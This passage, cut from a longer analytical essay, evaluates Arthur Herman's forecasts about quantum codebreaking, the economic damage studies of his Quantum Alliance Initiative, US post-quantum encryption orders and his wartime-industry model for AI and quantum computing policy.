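| Fowler and colleagues | 2012 | 2,000-bit number | about 1 billion | about 27 hours | surface code; errors at a tenth of the level it can tolerate |
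| Gidney and Ekerå | 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting grid; 0.1% errors; 1-microsecond correction cycle |
| Gidney | 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | same as 2019 |
| Babbush and colleagues | 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | superconducting grid; 0.1% errors; 1-microsecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues | 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 12,000 | about 264 days | movable atoms; about 0.1% errors; 1-millisecond cycle |
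| Cain and colleagues | 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 | 10 days | as above, with many operations in parallel |
| Cain and colleagues | 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | as above, with many operations in parallel |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | superconducting cat qubits |

The fall from a billion qubits to 10,000 therefore combines estimates for different targets and hardware. The 2019 and 2025 estimates are the easiest to compare because they share the same target and hardware. The 10,000 figure applies to elliptic curves, and the smallest design, with 9,739 atoms, would need about two and a half years per key on the paper's own timing formula. Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut his figure by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions, and the lower RSA estimates use different ones.

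Some of these assumptions are generous. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's million-qubit estimate assumes no defective qubits. Several estimates also come from companies, which have good reason to choose assumptions that suit their own machines, though the calculations may well be right. The 10,000-atom paper lists the start-up Oratomic as an affiliation for all nine authors, and Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, attributes the cat-qubit figure to the company of that name. IonQ, which has been a member of QAI, says that 20,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in under 26 days.

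### The date, the trend and the annealer

Herman's date was wrong. When Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the best neutral-atom experiments had run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 qubits. Another group had trapped 6,100 atoms but not computed with them. A government could be hiding a more capable machine, as Herman suspects of China, but it would have to be far ahead of every public laboratory.

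Herman was right about the trend. He noted that the estimated number of qubits needed to break encryption had fallen from a billion to 20 million, and wrote that researchers would soon be able to do it with "a lot fewer". Four years later, Gidney published a much lower estimate. But reducing the number of qubits an attack needs in theory is different from building a machine that can run it, and Herman moved too easily from one to the other.

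Later work has also supported Herman's suspicion that progress might be hidden. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits in case an adversary used them, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check that circuits of the stated size exist without seeing how they work. Future estimates may be harder for outsiders to follow.

His prediction about the annealer was the worst of the three. A quantum annealer is a special-purpose machine that searches for the lowest-energy arrangement of its qubits. To factor 21 on one, a programmer can encode two unknown numbers, p and q, and set the energy to (21 − p × q)². The energy is zero only when p and q multiply to 21, so factoring becomes an optimization problem.

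Herman called the annealer the "dirty bomb" of quantum codebreaking and compared a full quantum computer to a thermonuclear device. His evidence was a Chinese paper that factored a large number with 89 noisy qubits and estimated that 147,454 would be enough for RSA-768, a 768-bit number. The number it factored was most likely 1,005,973 (997 × 1,009), which any phone can factor instantly. Herman also called RSA-768 the factoring record for ordinary computers, but researchers had factored an 829-bit number in February 2020.

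The more basic problem is that a qubit count measures only how much space the problem takes up on the machine, not how long the search takes. A 2,048-bit number has vast numbers of low-energy wrong answers, and nobody has shown that an annealer can find the right one in a practical time. Every estimate in the table uses Shor's algorithm or a close variant, and the savings came from better arithmetic and error correction and from different hardware.

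Without the annealer, Herman also can't support his claim that Q-Day would put codebreaking within reach of small states and even non-state groups. The first machines that can run Shor's algorithm at this scale will probably be expensive and rare.

Organisations still have good reason not to wait. Gidney backs a draft NIST timetable that would phase out vulnerable systems after 2030 and ban them after 2035. He does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." This is a better reason than Herman's because it still holds if the forecast is wrong.

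### What the damage studies measure

QAI estimated the economic damage from Q-Day in two studies. One modelled a hypothetical quantum attack on the American power grid and estimated that it would cost more than $3.8 trillion of real GDP over six quarters. Hudson Institute's introduction to the work says the model used data from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, and it compares the result to the Texas blackouts of February 2021 on a national scale.

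The other study, Herman and Butler's *Prosperity at Risk*, examines an attack on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which settles each payment individually and immediately. If an attacker stopped those payments, banks expecting money would run short and might fail to pay others. Herman and Butler first modelled the direct effect on the bank under attack, then the spread through the financial system and the wider economy. They found that annual real GDP would fall by just over 10% in the baseline case and 17% in the worst case, an indirect loss of $2 trillion to $3.3 trillion, with a six-month recession.

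These estimates are very large, given that American real GDP fell by about 4% from peak to trough in the 2007–09 recession. The authors also say the damage could exceed that of the Great Depression, but their figures do not quite support this, since output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

Both studies estimate the loss if an attack succeeds, but neither result includes the probability that one will. Calculating an expected loss requires both numbers. Take two hypothetical probabilities for a successful attack on Fedwire. At 1% a year, the expected loss would be 1% of $2–3.3 trillion, or $20–33 billion a year. At 0.01%, it would be $200–330 million. The actual chance of this attack is close to zero until a quantum computer capable of it exists, and it should fall again as the Federal Reserve replaces its encryption.

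Even a small probability of a quantum attack could justify the cost of new encryption. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems outside national security to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) would cost about $7.1 billion over a decade. But the benefit of moving is only the loss it prevents, and hackers without quantum computers could still attack Fedwire or the power grid in other ways.

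Assuming that an attack would succeed also ignores how difficult it would be. To stop payments or shut down a power station, an attacker who has broken a key still has to get into the network, use the key before someone replaces it, and keep the system down long enough for the damage to spread. An operational error took Fedwire down for several hours in February 2021, and no financial crisis followed. Forged payments would be worse than an outage, because banks would not know which balances to trust.

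Herman and Butler acknowledge that they relied on assumptions and extrapolated data and made their calculations in mid-2022, but they think their results are probably too low. QAI's ties to security vendors are another reason to treat the totals as scenarios rather than forecasts.

### What the government has done, and what banks may still ignore

Herman and Butler made four recommendations:

- Fedwire should move to NIST's PQC standards on a clear timetable.
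- The Federal Reserve's chair should call a summit of the largest banks to get them to start planning.
- Congress should set a deadline for all 12 Federal Reserve banks.
- A task force at the Federal Reserve should oversee the move.

In August 2024 NIST published three standards for post-quantum cryptography (PQC), one for agreeing on secret keys (FIPS 203) and two for digital signatures (FIPS 204 and 205). *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that NIST added a roadmap in October 2026 to help organisations plan the change. Google has set a 2029 target for its own move to PQC, but this is not a prediction that Q-Day will come that year.

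The June 2026 order is the closest the government has come to the deadlines Herman wanted. The Federal Register (2026) lists it as Executive Order 14412, though early coverage, including ExecutiveGov's, gave the number as 14409. Its deadlines for agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, while national security systems are handled separately. The earlier deadline for key exchange makes sense because harvested data is at risk there. *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that three days after the signing, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans.

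The order also affects some private companies. By 19 December 2026, federal procurement officials must propose a rule that would require certain government contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030. *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as speeding up PQC in critical private-sector systems. However, the order only tells agencies to "assist" owners of critical infrastructure with migration plans. A bank or utility without a covered government contract has no deadline under the order.

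It is less clear whether the order's deadlines bind the 12 reserve banks that run Fedwire. The order never mentions the Federal Reserve. The legal definition of "agency" it uses includes the Fed's Board of Governors, but the reserve banks are separate corporations. Congress does not appear to have set the deadline that Herman and Butler asked for, and there is no public sign of their summit or task force. The two systems at the centre of QAI's damage studies are therefore among those the order does least to protect. Market pressure may help, since banks and utilities buy much of their software from companies that also sell to the government.

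There is no evidence that Herman influenced any of this. NIST began its search for new standards in 2016, before QAI existed, and many cryptographers were asking for the same thing. The order also covers only PQC, not quantum key distribution, which Herman and Butler had listed as another option.

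## How he would win: wartime industry as the model, and AI joined to quantum computing

Besides defending the United States with new encryption, Herman wants it to build the first large quantum computer and use AI to revive its industry. His models are two American successes of the Second World War: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the conversion of private factories to war production, which he described in *Freedom's Forge*. These models conflict on the role of government. The government ran the Manhattan Project, while Herman admires the factories because, in his telling, officials mostly left them alone.

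### A Manhattan Project for quantum computing

In *The Computer That Could Rule the World*, an October 2017 Wall Street Journal column, Herman called for a new Manhattan Project to win the quantum race. It would combine federal money, the efficiency of private companies and the knowledge of universities and national laboratories. He put the cost of the original project at about $30 billion in today's dollars. But the only budget he cited for the new one was an industry proposal for $500 million over five years, about a sixtieth as much. A year later, the National Quantum Initiative Act provided more than twice the proposed amount.

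Herman's wartime comparison was about coordination. In *Winning the Race in Quantum Computing*, a 2018 essay for the journal American Affairs, he wrote that "simply spending more money is not the answer". He wanted a national strategy with priorities and deadlines, a National Quantum Security Council, and a "Quantum Alliance" with countries such as Canada and Australia. He found that their governments had little systematic cooperation with Washington on quantum technology.

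Even so, Herman relied heavily on the claim that China was outspending the United States by "nearly 30 to 1", which he made in *At Last America Is Moving On Quantum*, a 2018 Forbes column. His own figures give a ratio of between 20 and 23 to 1. He compared a Chinese laboratory in Hefei, with a budget of $10 billion to $11.4 billion over two and a half years, with American federal research spending of $200 million a year. He was also comparing a planned budget with actual spending, and he left out Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, which he considered the world leaders in quantum computing.

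### Who leads, and in what

The United States still leads in most quantum research, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025). Congress created the commission to study the security risks of trade with China, so it has no obvious reason to play down the threat.

China leads in quantum communications, as Herman said it did in 2018. Its network for quantum key distribution (QKD) spans more than 10,000 kilometres and reaches 80 cities. The value of this lead is less clear, because the network depends on relay stations of the kind the National Security Agency criticised.

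The commission puts China close to parity with the United States in superconducting quantum computers, but China's commercial sector is weak. Only two Chinese companies made a 2025 list of the top 80 in quantum computing, and Alibaba and Baidu have closed their quantum laboratories, reportedly under government pressure to centralise the work. This supports Herman's view that central control stifles innovation. However, the commission leaves open which country's model will win, and it assumes that China is hiding its most advanced work on codebreaking, which may be right but is hard to test.

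In a 2026 Hoover Institution essay, Eyck Freymann, Sebastian Orbell and colleagues call it a "category error" to apply the model of a two-horse sprint too rigidly to quantum technology. Computing, communications and sensing are developing at different speeds, and no country can supply all the parts. Finland makes some of the best refrigerators for cooling quantum chips, the Netherlands and Switzerland make detectors, and Japan makes lasers and optics. A country that controlled one essential component could hold up everyone else.

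This is a good objection to Herman's 2017 column. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to a field in which Freymann and colleagues expect other countries to learn of a breakthrough within months. The objection is weaker against his 2018 essay, where he recommends an alliance, as they do. They also call quantum computing a geopolitical race "at bottom". They differ from Herman mainly in emphasis, since he wants allies so that America can win, while they think America can't have the technology without allies.

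### Knudsen's terms

*Freedom's Forge* follows two businessmen. William Knudsen, a Danish immigrant and president of General Motors, agreed in 1940 to organise American rearmament for a dollar a year. Henry Kaiser mass-produced Liberty cargo ships and then small aircraft carriers.

Knudsen told President Franklin Roosevelt that American industry would need 18 months to retool. Herman (2026), in *The Private Sector Goes to War*, gives the terms on which he worked:

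- The government went to the companies with the best engineers, even if they had never made weapons.
- It dropped its slow purchasing rules, paid advances, and covered a company's costs plus a fixed fee. Under the old rules, the Army had sent out 186 requests for proposals in the summer of 1940 and received two replies.
- Companies chose what to make. A Chicago jukebox manufacturer ended up producing rifles.

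American factories went on to make 86,000 tanks and 2.5 million trucks, and by 1944 they were finishing a plane every five minutes. But not all of Herman's figures are reliable. Herman (2025) writes in *How We Built the Arsenal of Democracy*, a National Review article, that the country was building 50 merchant ships a day by 1944. At that rate, shipyards would have built the 5,600 he counts for the whole war in under four months.

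Knudsen's terms could reconcile Herman's call for a national AI strategy with his hostility to central control. A broadcast summary on Audioboom describes his view as the government setting goals while private industry "determined execution". On this model, Washington could decide what it needs from AI, place orders, and leave the methods to companies.

Herman does not make this argument himself in his articles on wartime production, where he applies the model to defence manufacturing. In National Review he wants weapons factories to use AI and robots, and universities to develop AI and quantum computing for defence. He also expects technology executives, including Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, to answer a call like the one Roosevelt made to Knudsen. That expectation is optimistic for Google, which Herman had earlier criticised for leaving a Pentagon project.

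### Who paid for the factories

Herman gives too little weight to how much of wartime industry the government owned. *When the Government Owned Factories*, a 2026 history in American Affairs, describes how the federal Defense Plant Corporation built factories and leased them to private companies. By the end of the war, the corporation owned 10 to 12 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. Its investments accounted for 71 per cent of aircraft and engine production and 96 per cent of synthetic rubber.

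The DPC became necessary because generous loans were not enough to get companies to build plants. In June 1940 Knudsen asked for federal money so that the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright could build an engine plant in Ohio. Curtiss-Wright refused, even though the government would lend the full cost at 3 per cent, take repayment only out of engine sales, and let the company keep the plant after the war. Aircraft makers feared that military orders would stop before they had paid for their new plants, and a legal cap on profits made the deal less attractive.

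Clifford Durr, a government lawyer, proposed instead that the government own the plant and lease it to the manufacturer. If nobody needed the plant after the war, taxpayers would take the loss, while the company would be responsible only for running it well. This worked much better, and Curtiss-Wright came back for government financing in 1941. The United States made more than 96,000 aircraft in 1944, almost twice Roosevelt's original target.

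The historian Mark Wilson goes further in *Destructive Creation* (2016), describing business and government as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". Washington taxed excess profits and seized some companies over labour disputes or poor performance. Wilson also found evidence in business records that industry had campaigned to claim the credit, according to UNC Charlotte's *Historian’s Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017). If he is right, Herman's story is partly one that wartime companies told about themselves.

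Wilson's case also has gaps. In a review (Duncan (2017), in *Destructive Creation*), the economist Thomas Duncan finds the evidence inconclusive because large firms dominated the main contracts and some found ways around the profits tax. But "voluntary" is a misleading word for an economy in which the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, even though General Motors could still choose which weapons to make.

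Knudsen had also lost his job by then. Roosevelt replaced his office with the War Production Board in January 1942, and Knudsen spent the rest of the war as a general, solving problems in factories. Noah Smith, an economics writer, liked *Freedom's Forge* more than the other books he had read on the subject, but in Noahpinion's *Book Review* he still judged it "too one-sided", because nothing would have happened without government money. That seems right. Companies supplied the engineering and management, which Durr agreed the government could not quickly provide itself, and the government took most of the financial risk.

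### What carries over to AI

The main obstacle in 1940 was that companies would not build factories without guaranteed orders. AI companies have less of this problem, since private capital pays for most of their data centres. Washington can probably help them more with things they can't easily provide for themselves, such as power lines, permits and protection against foreign spies.

AI models also differ from bombers in that a company can copy a trained model almost for free. Ford needed a huge factory because every B-24 took labour and metal. Success in AI depends on how good the model is and how much computing power there is to run it. Knudsen's methods suit chips and drones better, because a country needs those in large numbers. They suit today's aircraft less well. In RealClearWire's *Mobilization Through Cooperation* (2025), Herman notes that a P-51 fighter cost $613,000 in 2025 dollars,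 while an F-35A costs $83 million, about 135 times as much.

When Henry Ford refused to build weapons for Britain, Knudsen could turn to other carmakers. Smith also points out that the Pentagon has no such alternative if only one company makes something it needs, and gives Elon Musk's satellite network Starlink as an example. AI is less exposed to this problem than satellite internet because several American companies make advanced models, though moving military systems from one model to another could still take time.

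China's industrial strength is a bigger difficulty. By Herman's own figures, the United States had half the world's industrial capacity in 1945 and has less than 16 per cent today, while China has just over 30 per cent. In a long contest of production, China would now have the advantage that America had then. Herman answers that America has more talent and venture capital, but he exaggerates the gap in capital by comparing a $1.3 trillion American market with a single year of new Chinese investment, about $70 billion.

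### Joining AI to quantum computing

Herman connects AI and quantum computing in *The Great Covergence* (the misspelling is in the original), a guest post for The Quantum Insider. The post has no date, but he probably wrote it around 2024, since he mentions a decade of watching technology from Hudson and a "current craze" for generative AI. He argues that quantum computing will add little to generative AI, which he associates with entertainment and office work, but much more to industrial AI, by improving supply chains, molecular simulation, robots and the power grid. He also predicts that combined quantum and AI systems will break public-key encryption much sooner than experts expect.

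Herman's claim about simulation is well supported. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, and the work of simulating them on an ordinary computer can grow exponentially with the number of interacting electrons, so a machine made of qubits has a natural advantage. The Hoover Institution authors consider simulation and codebreaking the only two clear uses for quantum computers.

He is probably right about generative AI too. A generative model learns from enormous amounts of text and images, and loading such data into qubits can take so long that it cancels out any time saved later. Training is another problem. In many designs for quantum machine learning, an ordinary computer repeatedly adjusts the settings of a quantum circuit to improve its answers. In large circuits, researchers can encounter what they call a barren plateau, where most adjustments change the result by too little to measure, so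 the computer can't determine which ones would help.

But these problems also affect the uses Herman favours, such as pattern matching. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student, showed that an ordinary algorithm could come close to matching a quantum method for recommending products to customers that had seemed exponentially faster. Quantum machine learning looks more promising when the data come from a quantum experiment, but managing a supply chain doesn't involve data of that kind.

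Optimization is where Herman's case is most doubtful, although the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also lists it among the expected uses. The best general quantum method for searching through *N* unsorted options, Grover's algorithm, needs about 0.8 × √*N* steps. For a trillion options, that means about 800,000 steps instead of a trillion. This sounds decisive, but quantum operations are slow. Suppose that checking each option takes 1,000 operations:

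- A quantum computer performing 65,000 operations a second, the speed Google's researchers assumed in their estimate for breaking elliptic curves, would need more than three hours.
- An ordinary chip performing 10 trillion operations a second would check every option in under two minutes.

In this example, the quantum computer would catch up only at about 15 quadrillion options, when both machines would take 17 days. Real logistics software is even harder to beat because it uses shortcuts instead of checking every option. A better quantum algorithm could change this, but nobody can predict when one will be found. Herman also does not explain how a quantum computer would help robots handle toxic materials "without missing a beat".

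His emphasis on combined systems is more sensible. Hudson Institute's *Advancing the Quantum Advantage* calls the combination of quantum and ordinary computing the "true path" to the technology, and it reports that most authorities do not expect full-scale commercial quantum computers until after 2040. That forecast fits poorly with Herman's prediction of Q-Day by 2026, though a codebreaking machine could arrive before a commercial one. Combining the two kinds of computing does little by itself to bring Q-Day closer, because the one quantum step in Shor's algorithm still needs all the qubits.

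### AI breaks codes on its own

AI did advance codebreaking in 2026, but without a quantum computer. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴, or 18 quintillion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day.

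HAWK, a candidate for a US standard in post-quantum cryptography (PQC), had survived two years of expert review. Herman expected AI to help quantum computers break today's encryption, but here AI alone broke a proposed replacement. The AI was a generative model, the kind Herman thought least useful for serious work.

The attack did limited damage because nobody had deployed HAWK, which was not one of the three standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024. The attack is still a good reason not to depend on a single mathematical method, which supports the layered protection that Herman's Quantum Alliance Initiative recommended. It is a weaker argument for QKD, which could not have replaced a signature method like HAWK.

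The news about RSA was less important. According to Scientific American, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, in September, seemingly without AI. PostQuantum.com then reported, in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), that the 896-bit challenge number had been factored too. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. The standard formula gives about 75 bits for RSA-896 and 110 for RSA-2048. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the RSA-2048 keys in common use are still tens of billions of times harder to break than RSA-896.

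### What Washington has ordered

The federal policy closest to Herman's 2018 plan is Executive Order 14413, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, the same day as the order on new encryption. The White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) sets a national goal of developing a quantum computer large enough for new scientific discoveries and delivering at least one to a Department of Energy site. The order also requires an updated national strategy, plans for American supply chains, and closer work with allies on research and export controls.

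Much of this resembles Knudsen's division of labour. The Energy Department specifies what the computer should do and looks for ways to work with private companies. The Commerce Department must plan how to attract them, perhaps with advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. The wartime government did something similar for machine tools, guaranteeing manufacturers a market and a price and paying 30 per cent in advance. This programme accounted for nearly half of the machine tools made between 1941 and 1945.

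The order is much weaker than its wartime counterpart, however. It tells the Energy Department to "explore" partnerships by 19 December 2026, does not commit the government to buying anything, and depends on money from Congress. The DPC had what one of its executives called "carte blanche" to draw on the Treasury. The order seeks a machine for science rather than codebreaking, though intelligence and defence officials must report annually on what commercial quantum computers mean for national security.

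Separately, the Commerce Department had already signed letters of intent in May to give nine quantum companies $2.013 billion in return for shares, according to The Next Web's *IBM lands $1bn as US backs nine quantum companies for $2bn*. About half is for IBM, which promised to add $1 billion of its own towards a chip factory. Public money makes more sense in quantum computing than in AI, because the Hoover authors warn that quantum companies may never find enough commercial customers to repay their investors. Curtiss-Wright had a similar problem in 1940.

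By taking shares, Washington has moved closer to Durr's approach than to the one Herman celebrates, although it will own minority stakes in companies rather than whole factories. The Commerce Department says the stakes protect taxpayers, according to Optics & Photonics News' *US Commerce Department Announces US$2 Billion in CHIPS Quantum Awards*. Durr gave much the same reason for keeping the factories publicly owned.
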